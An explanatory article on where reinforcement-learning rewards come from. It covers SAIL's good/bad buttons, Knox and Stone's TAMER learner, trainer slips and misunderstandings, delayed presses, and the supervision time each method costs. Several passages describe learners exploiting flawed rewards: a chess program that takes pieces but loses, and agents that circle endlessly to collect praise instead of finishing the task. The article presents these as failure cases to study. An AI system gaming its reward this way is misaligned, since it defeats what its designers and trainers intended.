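# Automatic and hand-delivered rewards in reinforcement learning: supervision cost, errors and safety

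## Where a learning machine's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by reward. The machine acts, receives a reward signal, which is a number rating the result, and adjusts its behaviour to receive higher numbers more often. Around 2000, teachers at Michigan State University used two buttons to send this signal to SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner), a robot that researchers there had built. The newspaper report *ROBOT* (Boyd, 2001) described SAIL as five feet tall, with one arm and a wheelchair base. People walked it along the corridors of the Engineering Building and taught it to follow spoken commands. When SAIL tried things on its own, a teacher pressed "good" to encourage an action or "bad" to discourage it, as Weng and Zhang (2002) explain in *Developmental Robots*. The learning software received each press as +1 or −1, according to *Novelty and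 Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots* (Huang and Weng, 2002).

Rewards can also be automatic. A program can compute the reward from sensor readings, a trained model can predict what a person would have pressed, or the robot can earn reward for encountering something new. These sources differ in how much human time they take and which mistakes they allow, and a machine that learns from mistaken rewards learns those mistakes. The reward channel is the whole path from what happened to the number the learner receives, including any people, sensors and software along the way.

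### States, actions and discounted reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. For a robot arm that moves objects, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might be +1 for each object put in its place, with a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. States and actions can be long lists of numbers, but the reward is always a single number.

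An agent chooses its actions according to its policy. Barto's introductory article *Reinforcement Learning*, which shares the textbook's title, defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Learning changes those probabilities so that the agent receives more reward over time.

"Over time" needs a definition, because an action that pays at once can spoil what comes later. The usual choice is the discounted return. A discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

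return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward one step after the action, r₂ the reward two steps after it, and so on. Suppose a robot can take a short cut that earns +1 at once and nothing afterwards, or a detour that earns nothing for two steps and then +2. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which is more than the short cut's 1. With γ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The rewards are the same in both cases, so whoever picks γ also influences which route the robot will take.

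The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the average discounted return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. An agent with accurate values for the best possible policy would only need to pick the highest-valued action in each state, without a model of how the world works. Many algorithms therefore estimate Q from experience, including Q-learning, which SAIL used.

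A reward rates the action the agent took but does not show which action would have been better. Barto treats this as a key difference from supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer. It makes rewards easy to give, since a person who cannot specify the correct motor voltages can still tell a good turn from a bad one. But rewards also carry little information, so the agent has to vary its behaviour to find out whether a better action exists. When success follows a long run of decisions, the agent also has to work out which of them contributed to it, which is called the credit assignment problem.

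Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals can be described as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They allow that the framework around it may not usefully cover every decision problem. They also warn that because the agent maximises the reward, the reward must represent what the designer wants. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, might find ways to take them and still lose the game. The reward should specify what to achieve and let the agent work out how.

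They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's own body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This boundary is conceptual and doesn't physically stop a robot's arm from reaching a reward button.

### Programming a robot before anyone knows its tasks

SAIL's buttons make more sense in light of what its builders were after. Developmental robotics aims at robots that keep acquiring skills through experience, roughly as children do, including skills that no engineer had in mind. Weng and Zhang put the contrast with ordinary robot-building in two short formulas. Ordinarily a human developer H receives a task T and the conditions Ec in which the robot will work (on land, say, or under the sea), and produces an agent to suit both:

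A = H(Ec, T)

In the developmental approach the task is missing:

A(0) = H(Ec)

The zero marks the moment when someone switches the robot on. Weng calls this the robot's "birth", meaning that it starts to interact with the real world, as he told Zacks (2003) in *Teachable Robots*. Before birth, the programmer writes a task-nonspecific developmental program, which governs how the robot learns and contains nothing about any particular job. According to Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, the programmer does not know what the robot's future owners will teach it.

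Weng and Hwang, in *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, use navigation to show what a programmer cannot build in without knowing the task. A programmer who knows that the robot must find its way around a city can create a list of nodes and make each one stand for a location. Without that knowledge, the programmer has no reason to put "location" into the program, and the robot must form its own groupings from raw camera images.

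Weng and colleagues cite work on ferrets to argue that one general program could plausibly do so much. Experimenters routed the nerves from the animals' eyes into the auditory pathway early in life. The auditory cortex gradually took on a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned visual tasks with it. This is decent evidence that the same learning machinery can serve more than one sense. It is not much evidence about motivation, because a general method of learning to see doesn't give a machine a general way to tell success from failure.

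After birth, the design of the program stays fixed, and teachers can affect the robot only through its sensors and its effectors, the motors and other parts with which it acts. Weng and Hwang defend this "closed brain" by comparing the teacher to a mother, who would find teaching her child too hard if she first had to see and understand the representations inside the child's brain. SAIL's teachers pushed force sensors on its shoulders to steer it, and Zacks describes Weng pressing small switches on its arm to convey that a toy was a Barbie and that it was small. When the robot was exploring by itself, teachers could press "good" or "bad".

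Weng and Zhang's argument about representations also applies to reward. To write "+1 for every metre of corridor without a collision", a programmer has to know that the robot will drive along corridors. If its owner later wants it to sort toys, that line of code is useless, and the owner is not allowed to open the program and replace it. The programmer cannot build in a task-specific reward, because no task has been chosen yet. All the robot's reward must come through channels that exist at birth or develop from those, and these channels must work for tasks that nobody has named.

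Weng and Hwang have a term for the channels that exist at birth. A "biased sensor" is one whose signals the robot prefers or avoids from the start, such as a sensor for pain or for sweetness. These belong to the robot's value system, the built-in mechanism that marks events as good, bad or novel. A spoken "good" is another matter. To a newborn robot it is only a sound, and it acquires a value later, through experience. (Boyd reported that SAIL's trainers sometimes said "Good" or "Bad" in place of pressing the buttons.)

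In this literature, "autonomous" means that the robot gains new skills without reprogramming, but people remain closely involved. Weng and colleagues write of a human "robot-sitter" and expect such robots to grow smarter "under our human supervision". Weng told Boyd that a child or an elderly person should one day be able to do the training. The approach saves programmers time but requires time from teachers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much teaching each new task takes.

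### Who issues the reward, and for how many tasks

A reward is manual if a person issues it while watching the learner, and automatic if it arrives without a person judging each act or episode. Either kind can come through a task-specific or a general-purpose channel. A task-specific channel needs rewriting when the task changes, while a general-purpose channel works unchanged for many tasks, including ones its designer did not foresee.

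| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | A person enters +1 each time a robot arm places an object | SAIL's "good" and "bad" buttons |
| **Automatic** | A program that computes the reward for one behaviour | A built-in response to sweetness, pain or novelty |

The robot arm is Sutton and Barto's example, but the person with the tally is an addition, since they do not specify who or what counts the objects. A sensor could do the counting instead, which would make the reward automatic without changing how the learning algorithm runs. Reinforcement learning does not require a human teacher. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, observe that researchers adapted it for human input by letting a trainer control the reward signal, assuming that human rewards are compatible with the kind described in the theory.

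SAIL's two reward buttons work for many tasks because the person pressing them judges what counts as good behaviour. A trainer can use them for a task involving corridors one day and one involving toys the next, without anyone changing the code. However, the trainer has to be present and attentive. SAIL's navigation software, which its teachers trained by pushing the robot rather than giving rewards, made about ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. No trainer could rate decisions at that pace, so button presses would have to be sparse, and each would have to apply to a period of behaviour. People also make mistakes in giving rewards, as Huang and Weng acknowledge.

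Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, who trained robots by reward, call the software in the table's automatic, task-specific cell a reinforcement program. It can rate every action without tiring, but an engineer has to write a different program for each behaviour.

A reward channel that is both automatic and general-purpose would work across many tasks, like the button, and keep running without a person, like the program. Weng and Zhang mention the simplest kind, in which the environment produces the reward directly when the robot comes upon a "sweet" or "bitter" object. No person judges anything, and nothing needs rewriting from one task to the next. A sweetness sensor, however, can't detect whether a toy went into the right box. An owner could hand the robot something sweet after every correct sort, but she would then be judging every attempt, so the reward would be manual again even though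 it came through the same sensor.

A channel's place in the table therefore depends on who or what decides when the signal fires, not on the hardware. A channel can be called "general-purpose" because it has no task written into it, as with sweetness, pain and novelty, or because an owner can use it to teach whatever task she likes, as with the buttons. A robot that is to learn unforeseen tasks without constant attention needs an automatic channel that can still be used to teach any task, which is much harder to build than a sensor with a built-in preference.

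### Three jobs inside "supervision"

Saying that automatic reward "removes supervision" does not distinguish between three kinds of human work: deciding what should count as good behaviour, issuing each signal, and checking whether the trained machine does what people wanted. The word understandably covers all three, since a trainer at SAIL's buttons did them in the same few seconds. She had an idea of a good turn, pressed a button when she saw one, and noticed whether the turns were getting better.

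When a reinforcement program issues the rewards, a person still sets the standard, but does so beforehand, in code. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, which Urzelai and Floreano wrote with colleagues including Dorigo and Colombetti, therefore describes the program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. General-purpose reward channels also rely on a standard set by a person, even though it does not refer to a particular task. In SAIL's value system, Huang and Weng had to decide the relative weights of punishment, positive reward and novelty, and they gave punishment the most weight and novelty the least.

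Someone still has to check the machine's behaviour when rewards are automatic, and this probably gets harder. Urzelai and colleagues make assessing behaviour the last step of their method for developing robots, because a trained robot can fall short in two ways. It may have failed to learn what its trainers taught, or it may have properly learned a lesson that was wrong. Low reward reveals a failure to learn. A wrong lesson can produce excellent reward, as with the chess program that takes pieces but loses games, so finding it requires judging the behaviour by something other than the reward. A trainer who gives rewards by pressing a button does some of this checking anyway. When a program gives the rewards, nobody has to watch, so someone has to plan the inspection and pay for it.

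The robot controller that Urzelai and colleagues built partly automates that inspection. Each of its modules is responsible for one behaviour, and a module's reinforcement program can also be used to measure its performance. When the share of positive signals drops below a threshold, for example 90%, learning switches back on automatically. This is a sensible way to catch a module whose performance has dropped because its surroundings changed, but it cannot catch a mistake in the reinforcement program, because the same program produces both the reward and the performance measure. A module that had learned the wrong behaviour well because of such a mistake would stay comfortably above 90%, so its learning would stay off.

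## Training a robot with a reward button

Training a robot with a reward button takes five steps. An engineer chooses the interface, decides what number each press stands for, works out which of the robot's past actions a press refers to, and writes the rule for updating the learner. Finally, someone decides when to stop training. The trainer sees only the buttons, but the engineer's choices determine how much a correct press helps and how much a wrong one harms.

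The interface can be very simple. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained Nexi, a wheeled robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a handheld remote of the kind lecturers use to change slides. One button gave a reward of +1 and another gave −1. A third turned learning off so that the trainer could watch the robot without changing it, and a fourth turned learning off and made the robot stand still, in case it was about to hit something.

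The trainer also needs to know what the robot is sensing. Nexi learned to move in relation to an object that the trainer could carry and that infrared cameras tracked. When the object left the cameras' range, the robot kept responding to the object's last recorded position, while the trainer judged those responses by its actual position. This was the most common cause of failed sessions until the researchers added an alarm.

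Rewards of +1 and −1 usually work for the button presses. When the trainer presses nothing, the learner can either treat this as a reward of zero or ignore it. The right choice here is less obvious, and it affects whether the learner retains what it has learned after the trainer stops pressing the buttons.

### SAIL's lessons by touch and by button

According to Weng and Zhang, SAIL's trainers first spoke a command, such as "arm up", and pressed the touch sensor linked to the motor for that action, so that the robot heard the words as it performed the action. They pressed the "good" or "bad" button only later, when the robot could respond more or less on its own. After 15 to 30 minutes with a particular trainer, SAIL followed commands correctly about 90% of the time.

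The test was a guided trip through the second floor of the Engineering Building, with 15 commands. Scores ranged from 80% for closing the hand to 100% for raising the arm, lowering it and looking in any of four directions. The trainer gave each arm and eye command only ten times, so the differences between their scores mean little. A command that works 90% of the time will score ten out of ten in about a third of such tests.

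The 90% figure mixes two teaching methods, so it can't show how much the buttons contributed, which may have been very little. In Boyd's newspaper account, Weng gave 90% as the result of 15 minutes of lessons by touch, and the buttons came later in a more advanced class. Weng also told Boyd that "good" and "bad" sped up learning, but neither account compares SAIL with a robot that learned by touch alone.

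Beginning with touch made sense because it shows the robot the correct action instead of rating its guess. If SAIL had to find the response to each of its 15 commands by trying the 15 actions in random order, it would make seven wrong guesses per command on average. The trainer would therefore press "bad" about 105 times before the robot had found every correct response once. With touch, the trainer could show it all the correct responses in 15 demonstrations.

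Huang and Weng report a cleaner test of the buttons on SAIL, without lessons by touch. The robot could turn its neck left, turn it right or keep still. Trainers kept moving a toy in front of it until keeping still had the highest value. At step 205 they punished keeping still, and its value turned negative. They rewarded both turns, the left more than the right, and the left turn finished with the highest value. Button presses alone can therefore redirect a robot's behaviour, although choosing among three neck movements is much easier than matching 15 spoken commands to 15 actions.

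### How much one mistaken press can change

In the neck experiment, SAIL's software revised its estimate of an action's value by the Q-learning rule:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state)

The update rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the latest experience replaces. The reward is r, and the last term carries value back from the next state, discounted by γ, so that a reward eventually reaches actions that came well before it. Updating every state after every press would take too long on a moving robot, so SAIL's software kept a queue of recently visited states and passed value back only along those. Huang and Weng still recommend rewarding good behaviour immediately whenever possible, as animal trainers do.

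SAIL's value system scales down each button press before it enters the formula, using weights for punishment, positive reward and novelty that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. A "bad" press then gives a reward of −0.5 and a "good" press gives 0.4. Ignoring novelty and future value, an action that has earned a long run of "good" presses has a value of about 0.4.

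Now the trainer presses "bad" by mistake. In their simulation Huang and Weng used an update rate of 0.8, which gives

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.32

With a rate of 0.1, the same mistake gives

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.31

If the other actions have a value of zero, the robot with the high rate now ranks its best action last, while the robot with the low rate still ranks it first. The table also includes the two rates Huang and Weng report for the real robot, which were 0.9 at the start and around 0.3 once trainers gave rewards. The last column shows the value after two more correct presses.

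| Update rate | Value after the mistaken press | Value after two correct presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

A high update rate makes the mistake worse but also lets the trainer correct it sooner, provided that the robot tries the action again, which may take a while. SAIL chose its actions by Boltzmann exploration, in which higher-valued actions are more likely and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly value counts. With three actions, two of them valued at zero, and a temperature of 0.1, the chance of choosing the good action is 96% before the mistake. Afterwards it is 92% at the low update rate and 2% at the rate of 0.8. At 2%, the robot would take about 50 steps on average to try the action again. At Huang and Weng's starting temperature of 10, all three actions stay close to one chance in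 three, so an early mistake hardly affects the robot's behaviour.

A low update rate tests the trainer's patience because the robot needs more presses to learn, although it sounds safer. Starting from zero, a robot needs one "good" press to value an action above 0.3 if its rate is 0.8, but 14 if its rate is 0.1. Huang (2005), in *Developmental Learning with Applications to Attention, Task Transfer and User Presence Detection*, makes the rate depend on the age of a state. A rate that starts high and then falls seems a reasonable compromise, since the first presses in an unfamiliar situation need to have a large effect and later ones should not erase what the robot learned from them.

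A robot can also unlearn an action when the trainer stops pressing the button, because this update treats a step without a press as zero reward. Again ignoring novelty and future value, an action valued at 0.4 would fall below 0.07 after five unrewarded repetitions at a learning rate of 0.3. Huang and Weng say a rewarded action kept its positive value in their simulation because they kept rewarding it. So a trainer who is satisfied with such a robot would do well to switch learning off before leaving.

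### TAMER: learning to predict the press

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, designed a learner called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) that treats presses differently. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they start from the idea that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action will lead. For example, a draughts teacher may object to a move that loses no piece now but will lose the game later (adapted from Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*). She is judging the move as a whole, so the learner doesn't need to add up future rewards to judge it.

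TAMER therefore fits a reward model, which predicts the reward that the trainer would give for each action in each state. This is supervised learning, but the "right answer" that the trainer supplies is her rating of the action, not the action she would have preferred. The program repeats the following steps for as long as it runs:

1. It reads any reward that the trainer has given since the previous time step.
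2. If there is some, it subtracts the reward that the model predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. If there is none, it leaves the model alone.
3. It reads the new state and predicts the trainer's reward for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction, then waits for the next time step.

When the trainer stops pressing the button, the robot leaves its model unchanged and keeps its current policy, so what it has learned doesn't fade. Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have finished training because she is happy with the result.

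The program always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so the trainer drives exploration through her feedback. If she keeps pressing "bad", the predicted reward for the current action eventually falls below that of some alternative, which the robot then tries. This doesn't work when there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about, and in that case Knox and Stone recommend a different way of choosing actions.

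Only the order of the predicted rewards affects behaviour. If the model predicts 0.2 for the right action and 0.1 for the wrong one, the robot behaves as it would with 0.9 and −0.9. A mistaken press does harm when it changes which action ranks first. To make that less likely on Nexi, Knox and colleagues predicted the reward for an action by averaging over similar past situations in which the robot had taken it. The number of situations averaged was the square root of the number of samples for that action, rounded down, so with 100 samples the program averaged ten. One mistaken −1 among nine correct +1s then lowered the average from 1 to 0.8, leaving aside a further correction that shrank predictions from less similar situations towards zero. With fewer than four samples, the program relied on a single past situation, so a mistake in the first minute could count in full.

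Ignoring future reward also makes more work for the trainer. She has to teach the robot the correct turn at each corner, because if she rewarded it only for reaching the kitchen, the model would learn only that the last action was good. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and describe learning from outcomes as a way to reduce the trainer's work. TAMER also learns her misjudgements about long-term consequences. If she thinks a bad opening move in a game is clever, losing later will not lower the reward the model predicts for that move unless she changes her mind.

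### Sharing a press among recent decisions

People need a moment to see what a robot has done, judge it and press the button, and a fast robot makes several more decisions in that time. TAMER assumes that each press refers to one recent decision and divides the credit among recent decisions according to how likely each was to be the target. The engineer supplies a probability curve for the trainer's delay, and each decision's share is the area under the curve for the period when that decision was in force. The shares add up to 1. Knox, Fasel and Stone based one version of this curve on a psychologist's measurements of how long people took to search a display and press a button.

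On Nexi, the researchers spread the credit for each press evenly over the period from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before it. If a robot decides ten times a second, as SAIL's navigation software did, this period covers six decisions, and each gets one sixth of the credit. The two most recent decisions get none, because nobody could have reacted to them yet.

Suppose the reward model stores one number for each combination of state and action, all starting at zero. When the trainer presses "good", the reward is +1. The model predicted 0, so the error is 1. The program changes each number by the step size, 0.6 in this example, times the error, times that decision's share. If the six decisions all differed, each number rises by 0.6 × 1 × 1/6 = 0.1. If the robot made the same decision in the same state all six times, the shares add up and that one number rises by 0.6.

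Spreading credit therefore works well when the robot keeps doing the same thing. When it changes its action several times within the period, a press meant for one decision gives equal credit to five others. More presses can usually correct this, because a decision credited by accident will sometimes also fall near a "bad" press. Errors from a slow trainer are harder to correct. If she always takes a full second to respond, the decision she means gets no credit, and six later decisions share the credit instead.

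The problem is smaller when the robot makes decisions less often. Nexi's turns lasted 2.5 seconds each and its other actions 1.5 seconds, partly because a change of action took some time to become visible, so a press could refer to at most two decisions. Actions this long are practical for a robot that drives around a room at walking pace or slower, but not for one that has to balance.

### Fast starts and low ceilings in Tetris

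Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling it. The program placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could rate individual placements. Nine people trained it using two keyboard keys, without being told how the learning worked. The researchers compared their results with published results for programs that learned from an automatic reward, the game's count of cleared lines.

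| Method | Average lines at game 3 | Best average | Games to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning before game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning before game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| CE+RL | No learning before game 500 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER's fast start is impressive, though the count of three games makes it look somewhat faster than it was. The table reports each trainer's third run, so the trainers had already practiced twice, although the program started from scratch. Even counting the practice games, TAMER reached that level with far less play than the methods that eventually overtook it. People can see at once that a placement leaves an awkward hole. A program that receives only line counts has to play on until the hole stops it from clearing lines, and then work out which placement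 caused the problem.

The program's low performance ceiling also has a fairly simple explanation. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the program play any better, and its policy was fixed from then on. A trainer who cannot tell which of two decent placements is better cannot improve the program further, but the computer can keep using the line count to distinguish good policies from slightly better ones for as long as it runs.

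The table does not show how much of the gap between 66 lines with human reward and half a million with automatic reward is due to the reward source, because the algorithms also differed. The choice of algorithm clearly accounts for much of the gap. Knox and Stone also trained Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the automatic reward, and it cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The genetic algorithm also used the automatic reward and cleared almost 20,000 times as many. The methods with the highest peaks search directly among complete policies, and policy iteration started from weights set by a person that could already clear about 30 lines.

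Knox and Stone made a closer comparison of TAMER and Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both used the same kind of linear model. Across 19 trainers, TAMER did better for the first five episodes than a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for 20 episodes, and after that the two were about level. TAMER stayed ahead throughout with the five best trainers but finished somewhat behind with the five worst. Programming knowledge made no obvious difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

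When both kinds of reward are available, Knox and Stone suggest relying on human reward early and on automatic reward for fine-tuning. That seems right for Tetris, but an owner cannot do this if nobody has written an automatic reward for what she wants her robot to do.

### The hours a trainer needs

Training a robot with the button takes little time for small tasks. Knox and colleagues used the same algorithm to teach Nexi five behaviours, including approaching an object, turning away from it and stopping at a polite distance. Active training took 27 minutes for the first behaviour and between 5 and 10 minutes for each of the other four. This is direct evidence that one pair of buttons can serve several tasks. However, the results favour the method, because Knox did all the training himself, the times leave out failed sessions, and the program received only the object's distance and direction.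 An engineer had chosen those inputs knowing that the tasks would involve movement around an object. SAIL's designers wanted to do without that kind of help.

Supervision time rises quickly if a person has to judge every action. One million judgements at 3 seconds each take about 833 hours, or nearly 21 forty-hour weeks without breaks. A single game of Tetris can require that many. Each piece fills four cells and each line on the usual board has ten, so clearing a line takes two and a half pieces on average. In a game of 66 lines, a trainer would judge about 165 placements, which would take about eight minutes. An average game by the genetic algorithm at its peak contains almost 1.5 million placements, which would take more than 1,200 hours to judge.

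TAMER's trainers avoided most of this work because the reward model generalises from the actions they judged to actions they did not. If a person had to judge only one in a hundred of the million actions, the work would take her a little over eight hours. The rewards for the other 990,000 would come from the model's predictions of what she would have pressed.

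## How trainers' rewards go wrong

When a reward model learns from 10,000 presses and supplies the other 990,000 rewards, it also copies the trainer's mistakes. The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether it recurs. If the trainer's finger slips now and then, the slips happen in different situations, and her correct presses soon outnumber them. But if she has misunderstood something, she makes the same mistake every time that situation comes up, so further presses reinforce the error in the model.

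### Slips average out and misunderstandings don't

Suppose an action deserves +1, but the trainer accidentally reverses a fraction e of her presses. The average reward for that action is then

(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

By the same reasoning, an action that deserves −1 averages −(1 − 2e). If one press in five is a slip, the averages are 0.6 and −0.6. The good action has the higher average as long as e is below one half.

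These are long-run averages, and a small number of presses can still mislead the learner. The table shows the chance that most of the presses for an action are wrong.

| Share of presses reversed | After 1 press | After 5 presses | After 15 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 21% |

At 40%, it takes about 100 presses to bring the chance down to 2%. Repeated presses help only if the learner averages its rewards, which SAIL barely did at its starting update rate of 0.9.

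Some trainers do reach an error rate of one half. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used two keys to teach a TAMER learner a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros*. A few got stuck and quickly alternated between "good" and "bad". The average reward is then zero for both good and bad actions, so the presses contain no information about the game. This pattern is easy to spot in a log. The researchers excluded 63 people in total, including these visitors and others who had misunderstood the instructions or interrupted their families.

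A misunderstanding is harder to find because the overall error rate can be low. Suppose a trainer judges 100 situations equally often. She is always right in 95 of them and always wrong in the other five, perhaps because the robot looks as if it is gripping an object when it isn't. Only 5% of her presses are wrong, but in those five situations e is 1, and the learner will prefer the wrong action however long she trains it.

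Asking the trainer to rate recordings of the same actions again would help to distinguish slips from a misunderstanding or a poor view. If she contradicts her earlier ratings, she is making slips, and more presses will help. If she repeats them but the robot keeps failing at the task, someone needs to correct her understanding or give her a better view.

### Late presses

On Nexi, TAMER allowed for a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in trainers' rewards. The same delay covers many more decisions on a robot that chooses actions more often. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a typical press came 6 to 24 decisions late.

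When a trainer rewards a robot late, the credit can go to the wrong action. These errors partly average out while the robot's behaviour varies, but they repeat if it follows a routine. For example, if a robot always stops just after turning, a slow trainer's praise for the turn will keep going to the stop. The sign of this would be that the robot stops more and more often while its turns get no better.

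TAMER shares out each press among earlier decisions, but an engineer can also shift the press back in time. MacGlashan and colleagues applied each ordinary press to the decision made six steps earlier, and to older decisions with a weight that shrank by 5% per step. A decision 24 steps back received about 40% of the full weight.

### Praise that makes finishing a bad choice

People praise more than they punish, even when the learner is doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Teachers used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and all but one taught the task successfully. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most teachers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

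Thomaz and colleagues suggest that teachers may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment to learners that could not clear ten lines a game.

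Generous praise does little harm to TAMER, which only compares the predicted rewards of the available actions. It can ruin a learner that adds up future rewards. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step that looks roughly right, and the task ends after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

If the learner wanders in a circle instead and the praise continues, the return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The learner therefore avoids finishing. To prevent this with a bonus, the trainer would have to make the last step worth more than 100. With a discount factor of 0.7, circling forever is worth only 3.3, so a final reward of 4 would be enough.

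This can happen even if the trainer praises only some steps of the circle. If she praises six steps in ten and punishes the other four, the average reward is 0.2 per step, which adds up to 20 at a discount factor of 0.99, still four times the value of finishing.

Knox and Stone studied these loops in six experiments. In the first, they took the reward models learned from the 19 people who had trained TAMER on Mountain Car and had another algorithm maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible task performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. Yet the predicted reward per episode was higher at 1 than at 0 for all 19, and reward that rises while task performance falls is the clearest sign of a praise loop.

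Those trainers had been teaching a learner that ignored future reward, and they might have changed their approach if they had seen it going round in circles. In the second experiment, people recruited online could see any such circling as they taught a simulated robot to reach water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1, and Knox and Stone kept the data of 42 people. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the water.

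Most trainers adapted to discount factors of 0.99 and 1 by punishing more than they praised, and one trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key worked. But Knox and Stone still found that 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop that would earn the agent positive reward on every lap. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had also created such a loop.

Making every reward negative would remove the loops, since each extra step would lower the return. But the learner would also seek any ending, including a crash. Knox and Stone prefer to let reward continue after the task is done. In their third experiment, with 107 trainers, the robot went back to the start when it reached the water, and later rewards still counted towards its return. If every step earns +1, finishing and wandering are both worth 100 under this setup, and any extra praise at the water makes finishing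 worth more. Trainers did about equally well at all discount factors below 1.

The robots that looked furthest ahead had also learned where the goal was, not just a route to it. Of the 19 successfully trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten squares that Knox and Stone chose off the best route, and nine found a way round a new obstacle. No robot trained with a discount factor below 0.9 got round the obstacle. A robot that has learned where the goal is does not need its trainer to approve every turn, which reduces her workload.

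The remedy depended on the grid being tiny. The program could update its value for every square about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a task with millions of states. In the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on squares near the robot, and the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. All values started at zero, so praise made the squares around the robot look better than any it had not yet visited, and the robot kept going back to them.

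The fifth experiment reused Mountain Car and the 19 earlier reward models. Restarting the task without cutting off the reward improved performance at discount factors of 0.3 and above, but performance was still especially poor above 0.9. In the sixth experiment, the researchers added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water was. Among 59 trainers, those whose robots had full updates and continuing reward again did best. When reward stopped at the pit or the water, robots with local updates succeeded more often than robots with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that this was because robots with local updates learned less well and so were worse at finding the loops. For present applications, they recommend ignoring future reward, as TAMER does, and accepting that the trainer must do more work.

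### Rewards for what the learner should do next

Sophie's teachers could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many teachers used them to point out what Sophie should pick up next. For eight of the 18 teachers, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used.

Thomaz and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 teachers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. This was the clearest case of a reward that could not be praise for anything Sophie had done, since leaving the bowl or tray empty on the shelf was not a step in baking the cake.

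Q-learning cannot distinguish advice from ordinary rewards, so it treated each of these rewards as feedback on what had already happened. If Sophie had just put down the flour and the teacher rewarded the bowl to suggest using it, Sophie learned that putting down the flour was good. The teacher may well do the same the next time Sophie faces the shelf, so more training will not remove the error. With a plain pair of buttons, the error would also be invisible in the log, which would show only a "good" after the wrong action. Many teachers eventually noticed that object rewards had no special effect and stopped using them.

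Clickable objects in the interface may have invited advice that a trainer with only two buttons would not try to give, but a separate way to give advice still seems worth having. Thomaz and colleagues planned to let trainers right-click an object, after which Sophie would try an action involving it. Li, Whiteson and colleagues report in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that Thomaz and Breazeal later found that this kind of guidance improved learning. They also found that having the learner look at the objects it might use next reduced redundant guidance but did not improve learning further. SAIL's touch sensors had already given its teachers a separate way to guide it.

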